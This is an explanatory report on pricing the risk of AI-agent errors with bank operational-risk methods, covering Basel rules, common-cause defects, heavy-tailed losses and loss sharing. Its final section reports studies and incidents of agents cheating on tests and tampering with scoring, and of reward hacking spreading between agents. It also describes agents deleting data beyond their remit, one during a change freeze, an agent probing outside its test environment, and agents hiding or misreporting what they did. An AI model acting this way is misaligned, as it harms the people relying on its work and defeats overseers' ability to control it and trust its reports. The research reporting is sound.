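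The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing internal models altogether, because their complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks' results impossible to compare. The resulting variation had "eroded confidence" in published capital ratios. The Committee's final reform, *Basel III* (2017), also aims to reduce excessive variation. It notes that many people lost faith in banks' reported ratios at the height of the financial crisis.

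Peters and colleagues opposed the change, but their own simulations show why the Committee worried. They modelled a medium-sized bank with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of them drawn from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Raising that distribution's spread parameter from 2.5 to 2.8 increased the average yearly loss by a third, from €136 million to €181 million, and tripled the 99.9% value at risk, from €1.8 billion to €5.5 billion. Two careful analysts with the same records could easily disagree by that much about the spread, and their capital estimates would then differ by a factor of three.

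The formula that replaced the models starts from a measure of the bank's income. The bank multiplies it by 12% to 18%, depending on size, and then adjusts the result, B, for its loss history:

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8),

where L is 15 times its average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. If L equals B, the multiplier is 1. If such a bank's losses doubled, its capital requirement would rise by about 24%. National supervisors may also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank, so that past losses make no difference.

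Bank modellers objected to the 2016 draft, which had a similar form. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, who worked at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, calculated in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that the required capital of two banks of similar size with opposite loss profiles could differ by at most 50%, whereas under a value-at-risk model it would differ by more than a factor of 30. They also objected that the requirement did not depend on what managers did to prevent losses. Peters and colleagues found that a bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next while its true risk stayed the same. They proposed keeping internal models and standardising how banks build them.

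Both replies show that the formula responds poorly to risk, but they are weaker on comparability. Mignola and colleagues simulated loss records for 134 combinations of settings and found that the standard formula gave more variable results than an internal model. But they fitted the same kinds of distribution that they had used to simulate the losses. Real banks do not know which distribution produced their losses, and much of the Committee's objection was to the different choices banks made.

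The Basel Committee reported that its revised operational risk rules were in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. EU law no longer permits internal models for operational risk (A&O Shearman, *EBA final report on amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations*, 2025). In March 2026, about 75% of members had adopted the outstanding Basel III reforms as a whole or would do so shortly (MLex, *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation*, 2026).

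The United States was still at the proposal stage in mid-2026. Its regulators issued new proposals in March and withdrew a 2023 version (R Street Institute, 2026, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*). The new version had no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). It would also let two classes of large bank below the very largest opt out, including from the operational risk charge (Clancy, 2026, *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges*).

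### The method inside one firm

The Committee withdrew these models as a basis for minimum capital but did not forbid banks to use them for their own decisions, and many still do. *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024), from ORX, an industry group that collects banks' loss data, reports that many banks see a chance to adapt the old models for day-to-day risk management. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, in the trade publication Risk.net, described plans to reuse them for the extra capital that supervisors set bank by bank.

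The Committee's complaint about comparability mostly does not apply to a firm choosing between two agents, because no outsider has to compare its figures with another firm's and it can use the same assumptions for both agents. Complexity is also less of a problem, since the firm has one process and two agents instead of 56 categories, and a short program can run the simulation.

With a frequency and severity model, a firm can also account for a switch from the expensive agent to the cheap one before it signs the contract, by changing λ from 1 to 10. Under the standard formula, a bank that made the same switch would see hardly any change in its requirement until new losses entered its ten-year average.

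Using the same assumptions for both agents does not, however, make up for the shortage of data. The firm weighs its losses against a fixed saving of $180,000, so an average severity that is wrong for both agents can still lead it to choose the wrong one. The Committee accepted that estimates from loss records might be unreliable when losses are few and heavy-tailed, and told banks to rely more on scenarios in those cases. A deployer is worse off than a bank, because five years of its records would mostly describe agents that it no longer uses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that actuarial models will always lag behind agents, because the length of task that agents can manage doubles about every four months.

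A manager who wants to book the $180,000 saving has a reason to choose a mild severity distribution, much as a bank gained from a model that produced a low number because it then needed less capital. The firm can guard against this bias by running the model with several plausible distributions and checking whether the choice of deployment changes. The available data can support this check better than they can support setting capital at the 99.9% level.

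### Errors that arrive together

The Poisson count holds only if one error does not make another more likely. That is plausible for a large office of clerks, who make different mistakes for different reasons. But one model handles all of a firm's invoices, usually under one set of instructions. If the provider updates the model and the new version misreads decimal commas, every invoice with a decimal comma may go wrong until somebody notices. The faulty update is a common cause, meaning a single defect or event that makes many tasks fail together.

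Three hypothetical agents each make an average of ten serious errors a year, and each error costs $20,000. The first agent's errors are independent, and its yearly count has a standard deviation of 3.2. The second agent's error rate varies from year to year, which modellers often describe with a negative binomial distribution, here with a standard deviation of 10.5. The third makes no errors in a normal year but has a 10% chance each year of a defect that causes 100 errors.

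| | Independent errors | Clustered errors | One defect, 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly loss | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of a year without errors | 0.005% | 9% | 90% |
| Chance of losing $1 million or more | practically zero | 0.9% | 10% |
| Yearly loss at the 99.9% level | $420,000 | $1.44 million | $2 million |

A firm with $1 million in reserves would be safe if errors were independent, but the defect would exhaust its reserves about once in ten years. If the firm could comfortably lose $2 million, the three agents would be equally good, because clustering does not change the average loss.

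The defect is also hard to discover. A firm would learn the error rate of the agent with independent errors within a year or two, but the agent with the defect has a 59% chance of making no errors in five years and a 35% chance of making none in ten. A firm that estimated λ by counting errors would probably rate the defective agent, the riskiest of the three, as the safest.

A common cause can also break the other assumption, that the size of each loss does not depend on the number of losses. A clerk can often recall one wrong payment the same day. If 100 go out at once, some of the money will probably be gone before anyone asks for it back, so the average loss rises with the count.

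Basel's rules for internal models required a bank to add up the value at risk of its different categories, as if their worst years coincided, unless it could justify a lower figure. If the firm used the cheap agent in two departments, each with ten independent errors a year, adding the two values at risk would give $840,000, while treating all 20 errors as independent would give $700,000. A defect that caused 100 errors in each department would cost $4 million, far more than either figure. Adding protects a bank only if the model for each category already includes the common cause. The rules also required banks to use scenarios in which several losses happened at the same time.

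### Why more tasks do not remove a common cause

An insurer usually reduces uncertainty by covering more customers, since independent losses average out. Averaging removes only part of the uncertainty when losses share a cause. Suppose an agent performs n tasks in a year, and a defect is present that year with probability q. Once we know whether the defect is present, the tasks go wrong independently of one another. The average loss per task is m₁ in a year with the defect and m₀ in a year without it.

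The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has two parts. One part is the variation among tasks in the same kind of year, v on average for a single task, which shrinks in proportion to n. The other is the variation between the two kinds of year. The variance of the average loss per task is therefore

v/n + q × (1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀)².

The second part does not depend on the number of tasks, n, because a defect that raises the loss on every task raises the average by the same amount however many tasks there are. As n grows, the variance falls towards this second part but not below it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives the same limit for a portfolio of insured tasks.

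For the agent with the defect, q is 10% and m₀ is zero. A hundred errors at $20,000 each, spread over 100,000 tasks, make m₁ $20. The second part is 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36, so the standard deviation is at least $6 per task, three times the average loss of $2. The table assumes that the defect affects the same share of tasks at any volume.

| Tasks a year | Standard deviation of the loss per task, independent errors | With the common defect |
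|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.63 | $6.03 |
| 1 million | $0.20 | $6.00 |
| 10 million | $0.06 | $6.00 |

Sharing the work between two agents helps more than adding tasks if their defects are unrelated. Suppose each agent handles half the invoices and has its own 10% chance of a defect that spoils one task in 1,000. The firm then has an 18% chance of a $1 million year and a 1% chance of a $2 million year, instead of a 10% chance of a $2 million year. Bad years come more often but usually cost half as much. If both agents run on the same model, one defect hits both, and the firm again has a 10% chance of a $2 million year.

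Buying from two vendors may not avoid this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of the underlying models, so a defect at one of them could hit thousands of insured firms at once. Like a single firm, an insurer that covered all of them could not reduce the variance of its yearly loss below a certain minimum, and that minimum would be much larger for the insurer.

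Gomes's subscription model treats customers as independent. Gomes notes that this assumption would fail if, for example, a new version of an AI model used more computing on every task, or attackers spread a trick that works on every customer's agent. Many agents can also cause one loss by acting together, as hundreds did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

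Gomes adds that no records exist for estimating how strongly such losses are correlated, and suggests cloud outages and faulty software updates as the nearest substitutes. Even a small probability of correlated losses can matter to the firm. At an average of $15,000 per error, the cheap agent costs $45,000 a year less than the expensive one. If it also had a 3% yearly chance of a defect causing 100 more errors, which would cost $1.5 million, the expected yearly loss from the defect would be $45,000, enough to cancel the saving. The firm would have a 74% chance of running the agent for ten years without seeing the defect.

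## Heavy-tailed losses and extreme value theory

So far, the yearly losses have come from errors of one or two fixed sizes. In the firm's own case, losses are Pareto-distributed, and the comparison between the two agents depends heavily on the tail exponent α.

### What makes a tail heavy

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe heavy tails with the formula

P(X > x) = L(x) / x^α,

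where L is a function that changes so slowly that multiplying a large x by ten hardly affects it. The Pareto distribution is the simplest case, because its L is constant. In the others, the Pareto pattern holds only approximately, and only for very large losses.

A heavy tail is different from a high variance. Suppose one agent's errors are equally likely to cost any amount from $10,000 to $1 million. Their standard deviation is about $286,000, but no error costs more than $1 million. Pareto losses with a minimum of $10,000 and an α of 3 have a standard deviation of only about $8,700, yet one in a million exceeds $1 million, and they have no upper limit.

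A high error rate doesn't make a tail heavy. An agent that makes ten times as many errors makes ten times as many of every size, so the proportion of small errors to huge ones stays the same. A lower tail index α increases the share of huge errors.

### Losses above a high threshold

A firm rarely knows the distribution of all its losses, but for the largest ones it may not need to. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 proved that, for nearly all the continuous distributions in common use, the losses above a high enough threshold follow approximately one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. If u is the threshold, the chance that a loss above u exceeds it by more than y is

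P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ × y/β)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ (xi) is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). The scale β, an amount of money, stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. The peaks-over-threshold method fits this curve to the losses above a threshold.

If ξ is below 0, losses cannot exceed the threshold by more than β/|ξ|. If ξ is 0, the probability of exceeding the threshold by a given amount falls exponentially with that amount. If ξ is above 0, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. The variance is infinite when ξ is at least 0.5, and the mean is infinite when ξ is at least 1. The table shows the effect of ξ for a threshold of $1 million and a β of $100,000.

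| Shape ξ | Tail exponent α | Average excess over $1 million | Chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | – | $83,000 | none (the maximum is $1.5 million) |
| 0 | – | $100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.25 | 4 | $133,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | $300,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 in 11 |

The firm's Pareto losses fit the formula exactly at any threshold above $10,000, with ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. Their average excess is u/(α − 1), which rises in proportion to the threshold. With an α of 1.5, errors above $100,000 cost $300,000 on average and errors above $1 million cost $3 million. If ξ were 0, the average excess would be the same at both thresholds.

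A ξ of 0 is not always reassuring. The lognormal distribution has a ξ of 0 in the limit, but in a bank simulation by Peters and colleagues (2016), a small change in its spread tripled the value at risk. The theorem also concerns thresholds that rise without end, whereas real records contain fewer losses above higher thresholds. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, describe the choice of threshold as a compromise between too few losses and a poor fit. This problem becomes severe when a firm has to estimate ξ from a handful of errors.

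### Why one error makes the bad year

If the firm's losses follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5 and an average of $30,000, about one pair of errors in 220 costs more than $600,000 in total, and in 93% of those cases one of the errors alone costs more than that. If losses followed an exponential distribution with the same average, about one pair in 23 million would cost that much, and one error alone would exceed $600,000 in only 10% of those cases.

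The difference comes from how fast the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. With an exponential distribution, doubling the size squares the (small) probability, so one loss of at least $600,000 is as unlikely as two of at least $300,000. With a Pareto distribution and an α of 1.5, doubling the size divides the probability by only 2.8, while a second large loss requires another rare event, so one very large loss is more likely than two large ones.

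Mathematicians call a distribution subexponential if this dominance of the largest loss holds for any number of losses. For a large enough total s,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > s) ≈ n × P(X > s).

The right-hand side is approximately the chance that at least one of the n losses exceeds s. All power-law tails and the lognormal distribution have this property.

### The single-loss approximation

Böcker and Klüppelberg used this property in 2005 to estimate a high quantile of the yearly loss without simulation. The number of errors in a year is random, so the approximation has to be averaged over the possible counts. The average of n is λ, which gives

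P(S > s) ≈ λ × P(X > s).

For the 99.9% level, s has to be large enough to make the left-hand side 0.001. It is therefore the amount that a single error exceeds with probability 0.001/λ. For the firm's Pareto losses,

(10,000 / s)^α = 0.001 / λ, so s = $10,000 × (1,000 × λ)^(1/α).

With an α of 2, the cheap agent's ten errors a year give $10,000 × √10,000, or $1 million. The expensive agent's single error gives $10,000 × √1,000, or about $316,000.

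This estimate counts only the year's largest error. Böcker and Sprittulla proposed in 2006 to add the average total cost of the other errors. If the yearly number of errors is Poisson, one huge error doesn't change the expected number of others, so the correction is the average yearly loss.

| Tail exponent α | Cheap agent, largest error only | Expensive agent, largest error only | Cheap agent, average added | Expensive agent, average added |
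|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $215,000 | $100,000 | $365,000 | $115,000 |
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $316,000 | $1.2 million | $336,000 |
| 1.5 | $4.6 million | $1.0 million | $4.9 million | $1.03 million |
| 1.1 | $43 million | $5.3 million | $44 million | $5.4 million |

The correction makes up 41% of the cheap agent's total at an α of 3 but only 6% at 1.5. The approximation is less reliable when the tail is lighter. If every error cost $20,000, the formula would give $20,000 for the cheap agent, or $220,000 with the average added, but the right answer is $420,000. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* reports the same pattern for lognormal losses. The formula approached the exact result at very high quantiles when the distribution was widely spread, but was very poor when it was less spread.

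Peters, Targino and Shevchenko (2013), in *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations*, warn that such formulas may be inaccurate except far out in the tail, and advise checking them against numerical methods. Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012), in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*, derived a series of further corrections. Adding terms improved their estimates up to a point, then made them worse.

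The formula is still useful for showing which inputs matter most. If the firm's estimate of λ is half the true value, the cheap agent's true figure at an α of 2 is 1.4 times the estimate. If the firm takes α to be 2 when it is really 1.5, the true figure is 4.6 times the estimate. The firm therefore gains more from narrowing down α than from the same work on λ, at least for judging a very bad year.

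### What a tenfold gap in frequency is worth

In the formula, λ is raised to the power 1/α, so ten times as many errors multiply the loss at any given high quantile by 10^(1/α). This factor is 2.2 when α is 3, 3.2 when α is 2, 4.6 when α is 1.5 and 8.1 when α is 1.1.

The cheap agent's average yearly loss, in contrast, is always ten times the expensive agent's. A firm that compared only the 99.9% losses at an α of 2 would conclude that the cheap agent is about three times as risky and miss most of the difference in what the two agents cost over many ordinary years. As the tail gets heavier, the dollar gap between the 99.9% losses grows much faster than their ratio. The cheap agent's uncorrected 99.9% loss is $115,000 above the expensive agent's at an α of 3 and $3.6 million above it at 1.5.

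### When the heavier tail outweighs the lower error rate

Both agents have had the same α so far, but a firm might trust the expensive agent with larger payments, giving its rare errors a heavier tail. In *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, Ahn and Kim (2025) compare systems, such as rival self-driving algorithms, whose losses have power-law tails. They prove that if one system has a lighter tail than all the others, it ranks best at every sufficiently extreme level, whether one ranks the systems by the probability of exceeding a threshold, the expected excess over it, value at risk or expected shortfall (the average loss in a given worst fraction of cases).

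Ahn and Kim call ξ the "tail index" and write it as β. They note that most other work uses the term for α, so a "smaller tail index" means a lighter tail in their paper but a heavier one in most others.

Error frequency doesn't affect which agent is riskier at very large losses, because it multiplies the probability of a loss by the same factor at every size. If the agents differ in α, the ratio between their probabilities grows without limit as losses get larger, so it eventually exceeds any gap in frequency. In principle, then, the agent with the heavier tail is more likely to cause a sufficiently large loss, even if it makes one error for every thousand the other makes.

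The theorem doesn't specify how extreme a level is sufficient, but for the firm this is easy to calculate. The two agents make errors above x equally often when 10 × (10,000/x)^(α of the cheap agent) equals (10,000/x)^(α of the expensive agent). This gives

x = $10,000 × 10^(1/d),

where d is the difference between the two exponents. The table assumes that the expensive agent has an α of 1.5.

| Cheap agent's α | Size above which the expensive agent makes more errors | How often the expensive agent makes one that large |
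|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $100,000 | once in 32 years |
| 2 | $1 million | once in 1,000 years |
| 1.75 | $100 million | once in 1 million years |
| 1.6 | $100 trillion | once in 10¹⁵ years |

With tail exponents of 2 for the cheap agent and 1.5 for the expensive one, the agents have the same 99.9% loss, about $1 million before the correction, and the expensive agent is riskier at any more extreme level. With exponents of 1.6 and 1.5, the expensive agent is safer at every level that could matter. A firm worth $10 million could not lose more than that, so the theorem would affect its choice only if the exponents differed by at least a third.

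Ahn and Kim also compared two ways to choose the safer system from samples. One counts the sampled losses above the threshold, and the other estimates ξ for each system and chooses the lowest. They proved that once the threshold grows fast enough relative to the number of samples, counting fails with near certainty while comparing ξ succeeds. Counting fails because samples rarely include such large losses. Among 1,000 errors with an α of 1.5, the largest typically costs around $1 million, so a count of errors above $10 million is usually zero for every system. Ahn and Kim treat a tie as a wrong choice, which makes counting look worse than a coin toss. For value at risk, their rule of thumb puts the boundary at roughly the square root of the sample size, so with a million samples, comparing ξ becomes the better method beyond about the 99.9% level.

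If two systems have the same ξ, comparing their estimated ξ ranks them no better than chance. In that case, Ahn and Kim start from a quantile they can estimate reliably from the samples and use ξ to extrapolate to the extreme level, so the ranking also reflects differences in scale and frequency. In the firm's original case, both agents have the same α, so only these differences matter, and the cheap agent is riskier at every level.

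### Losses with an infinite mean

When α is 1 or below, the averages used so far do not exist. Dividing $10,000 by a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is enough to produce a Pareto loss with an α of exactly 1. Researchers studying bank losses disagreed about whether real losses behave this way.

In *The modelling of operational risk* (2004), Moscadelli analysed more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks had reported to the Basel Committee. He found that the generalised Pareto distribution described the largest losses well. Cirillo and Taleb report in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (2016) that his estimates of ξ were above 1 for six of the eight business lines, with a maximum of 1.39. They count three lines in which ξ was significantly above 1 at the 95% level (corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement), while Chen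 and Wang count two.

Payment and settlement is the business line most like paying invoices, and its ξ was 1.23. If the firm's errors had this tail, the single-loss approximation would give a 99.9% yearly loss of about $830 million for the cheap agent and $49 million for the expensive one. Both figures are implausibly large for a firm that saves $180,000 a year by choosing the cheap agent, but they follow from the estimated ξ.

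Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to the consequences of infinite-mean models for risk management. One consequence, as Cirillo and Taleb summarise it, is that one loss causes ruin, since a single loss can exceed all the capital a bank holds. The heaviest tail also dominates a sum of losses, so if one business line has infinite-mean losses, the whole bank does too. The same would be true of a firm that ran agents in ten departments and had infinite-mean losses in one.

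Some of the evidence for an infinite mean comes from combining the records of many banks. Horbenko and colleagues point to studies in which individual banks' losses had a finite mean and infinite variance, and only the combined data suggested an infinite mean. Combined data also tend to contain too many large losses, because outside databases record only losses above a minimum, which ranges from €20,000 to $1 million. Chen and Wang list published estimates from outside banking that also imply an infinite mean, with α between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and about 0.65 for detected fraud in firms. Cyber incidents and fraud are closer to an agent's possible errors than the earthquakes and wildfires also on their list.

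### No real loss is infinite

Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models of losses because they often fit the data better. The usual objection is that all money is finite, so every real loss has an upper bound and therefore a finite mean. Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite, but they warn that cutting off the tail, or replacing it with a lighter one, can give misleading results. They add that a finite average of past losses does not rule out an infinite mean.

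The break-even price of $20,000 assumes a finite average cost. With an infinite mean, both agents have an infinite expected cost, so the firm can't choose between them by comparing averages. Chen and Wang suggest comparing two such risks quantile by quantile and adding up the differences. By this test the firm should choose the expensive agent even if the cheap one saved $180 million a year, because the gap between the highest quantiles grows without limit. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 is a similar result, in which the possibility of extreme catastrophe overwhelms any ordinary weighing of costs. No firm could follow such advice, so the firm has to include a bound in the model before it can set a price.

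Cirillo and Taleb do this in a way that keeps the extreme value methods. They start from the fact that a bank worth $10 billion is ruined equally by a loss of $10 billion or $15 billion. If H is the bound and L the smallest loss, they transform each loss Y into

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

This barely changes losses far below the bound. With an H of $100 billion and a very small L, a loss of $1 billion becomes $1.005 billion, and a loss of $50 billion becomes about $69 billion. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit, so the generalised Pareto distribution can be fitted to its tail even if ξ is above 1. Reversing the transformation gives the distribution of the real losses, whose mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb call it the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data alone.

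They tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses between 100 and 100 million, drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution with an α of 0.8. The true mean was 5,940, but the sample average was only 3,516 because the sample contained too few of the largest losses. A standard fit gave an α of 0.81, which would imply an infinite mean. Their method estimated the mean at 5,922. The test favoured the method because they gave it the correct upper bound, which a firm would have to estimate.

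Cirillo and Taleb then applied the method to Moscadelli's estimates, with a bound of $100 billion. The 99% value at risk hardly changed. In trading and sales, the average loss beyond that level was almost nine times the median that Moscadelli reported. Much of this gap arises because rare, enormous losses raise an average far more than a median. Halving the bound lowered the average by 13% in corporate finance and changed the value at risk by no more than 0.01%.

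The choice of bound therefore affects the average but has almost no effect on quantiles far below the bound. If the firm's α were 0.8 and no error could cost it more than $10 million, the average error would cost about $159,000, eight times the break-even price. Limits that the firm sets deliberately affect the average in the same way.

The bound applies only to the deployer's own loss. Cirillo and Taleb exclude losses that spread from a bank to the rest of the financial system, and an agent's error can likewise cost customers and suppliers more than the firm is worth. The bound can also be higher for an insurer that covers several firms. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, give the example of a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. Each of its contracts has a maximum claim, but it may hold many contracts on the same source of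 risk, and each one adds to its maximum loss. An insurer of many deployers that all rely on one model would be in the same position.

### When sharing losses makes matters worse

Suppose ten firms each use the expensive agent, average one serious error a year, and agree to share all losses equally. The group averages ten errors a year, so its yearly loss has the same distribution as the cheap agent's, and each firm pays a tenth of it. The table gives the loss at the 99.9% level from the single-loss approximation, without the correction for the average.

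| Tail exponent α | Firm on its own | Firm's share in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $316,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | $1.0 million | $464,000 |
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.8 | $56 million | $100 million |

In the group, each firm helps pay for ten times as many errors but pays only a tenth of each. A single error has to exceed $10 million to cost a member more than $1 million. With an α of 2, such an error is 100 times rarer than one above $1 million, which far outweighs the tenfold increase in errors. With an α of 0.8, it is only 6.3 times rarer, so the chance of paying more than $1 million rises by more than half.

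Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for independent Pareto losses with an α of 1 or below, a firm is more likely to run out of money if it shares its losses than if it keeps them, whatever amount it has in reserve above the smallest possible loss. The result also covers some negatively dependent losses, meaning that a large loss for one firm makes large losses for the others less likely. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension to Pareto losses with different distributions, where spreading the risk more evenly also makes it worse.

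Chen and Wang report that, in one family of models, stronger positive dependence between losses made large totals more likely when the losses had finite means but less likely when the means were infinite. A firm therefore can't assume that the rules for combining finite-mean losses, such as independent errors being safer than errors with a common cause, still hold when the mean is infinite.

Chen and colleagues also proved that if losses have a finite mean, sharing them must be at least as good as keeping one's own at some level. Real losses are bounded, so their mean is finite and this result applies to them. Even so, *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that for any one chosen level, such as 99.9%, keeping one's own losses is still better if the bound is high enough.

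In the example with an α of 0.8, "high enough" means about $560 million for a single error. Below that, a member's one-tenth share of even the largest possible error is less than the $56 million it risks on its own. If no error could cost more than $10 million, a firm on its own would have a 0.4% chance of losing that amount in a year, so its 99.9% loss would be about $10 million. In the group, its share at the same level would be about $2 million. Sharing would then protect it well, even though its records would look just like those of a firm with an infinite mean.

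## What is known about how often agents err and what it costs

The firm can look for its missing figures in tests, which give error rates, in incident reports, which give counts, and in accounts and insurance claims, which give dollar losses. For agents, test results are plentiful and reported incidents run into the thousands, but systematic records of dollar losses don't yet exist. One reason is that insurers mostly cover agents' errors unintentionally, under existing cyber or professional liability policies, so the claims are hard to identify as agent losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers pool their incident records in a shared database, as they have done for cyber insurance.

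### How often agents cheat in tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, covers how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

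| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Serious errors a year, if GPT-6.2 Astra made one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 79 |

The last column assumes that the same share of every model's cheats does serious damage, which nobody has checked. On that assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon differ by a factor of ten, as the firm's two agents do.

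Even then, the rates are imprecise. The interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so Opus 5.5 could make anywhere from 1.5 to about 10 serious errors for each one by GPT-6.2 Astra. If Opus 5.5 saved a deployer $180,000 a year, the break-even price of an error would be between about $21,000 and $360,000, before allowing for uncertainty in Astra's own rate.

### Whether cheaper models cheat more

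The extremes of the ranking suggest that they do. A model from Flash, Google's low-cost line, had the worst score. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

The pattern disappears near the top. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work, so Sol should be cheaper. Their cheating rates differ by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty around a typical score.

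A model's developer and age seem to matter at least as much as its price. The seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's Opus models fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5. Prices can also fall as models improve. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). A deployer that keeps an older model could therefore pay more for an agent that errs more.

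Token prices are also a poor guide to what a task costs. At Fable 5.2's prices, an attempt that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 7,500 costs $1.90, the same as an attempt by the firm's expensive agent. A model with half the token price that used three times as many tokens would cost $2.85 per attempt. To test properly whether cheap agents make more errors, a study would need to measure cost per success and error rate on the same tasks, as Styles and Miller did for office work.

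### Why a cheating rate is not a rate of serious errors

Most cheats cost far less than a serious error, and often nothing. If every cheat were a serious error, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate would mean 800 serious errors in the firm's 100,000 tasks, costing at least $8 million a year.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules forbid. AISI tested five models on simulated hacking tasks and found cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. In one run, a faulty setup had made the task impossible. The agent kept trying and ran code to reach internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked no data, but an agent that behaved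 the same way with access to a company's payment system might have done a great deal of damage.

An agent can also make a serious error without cheating. If it misreads a decimal comma and pays a supplier a hundred times too much, it has broken no rule, so it would still get a perfect score on a test that checks for cheating.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test as well as the model. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up the answer online. An earlier audit of a similar benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Instructions that forbade specific behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models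 cheated more when told not to.

These results also affect the cost per success. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but honestly solved only 26.1%. If the same share of the cheap agent's apparent successes were false, each real success would cost the firm about $0.32 instead of $0.20. The actual increase is probably smaller, because invoices give an agent fewer chances to look up the answer than a published hacking exercise does.

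A rate measured on agents working alone may also underestimate the rate for agents working together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Some of the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

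A single cause can produce many agent errors even when the model has no defect. If a firm's agents shared notes on how to clear difficult invoices, for example, one bad shortcut could affect hundreds of payments.

### What reported incidents cost

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools, deleted the live database of a project that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had ordered a freeze on changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent also told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the system back to an earlier state.

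When an agent deletes a company's database, the dollar loss depends mostly on how well the company can recover the data. If it restores the database within an hour, the harm is little more than an hour of downtime, but the same command may destroy years of records if there is no working backup. An incident report that describes the deletion but not the recovery therefore gives almost no information about severity.

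Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is the largest public collection of such reports, with 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. It grades the harm but doesn't estimate its cost in money. An AI classifier sorts the reports, and nobody has verified the events.

| Harm | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible, no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
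| Minor, recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant, real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe, irreversible or critical | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

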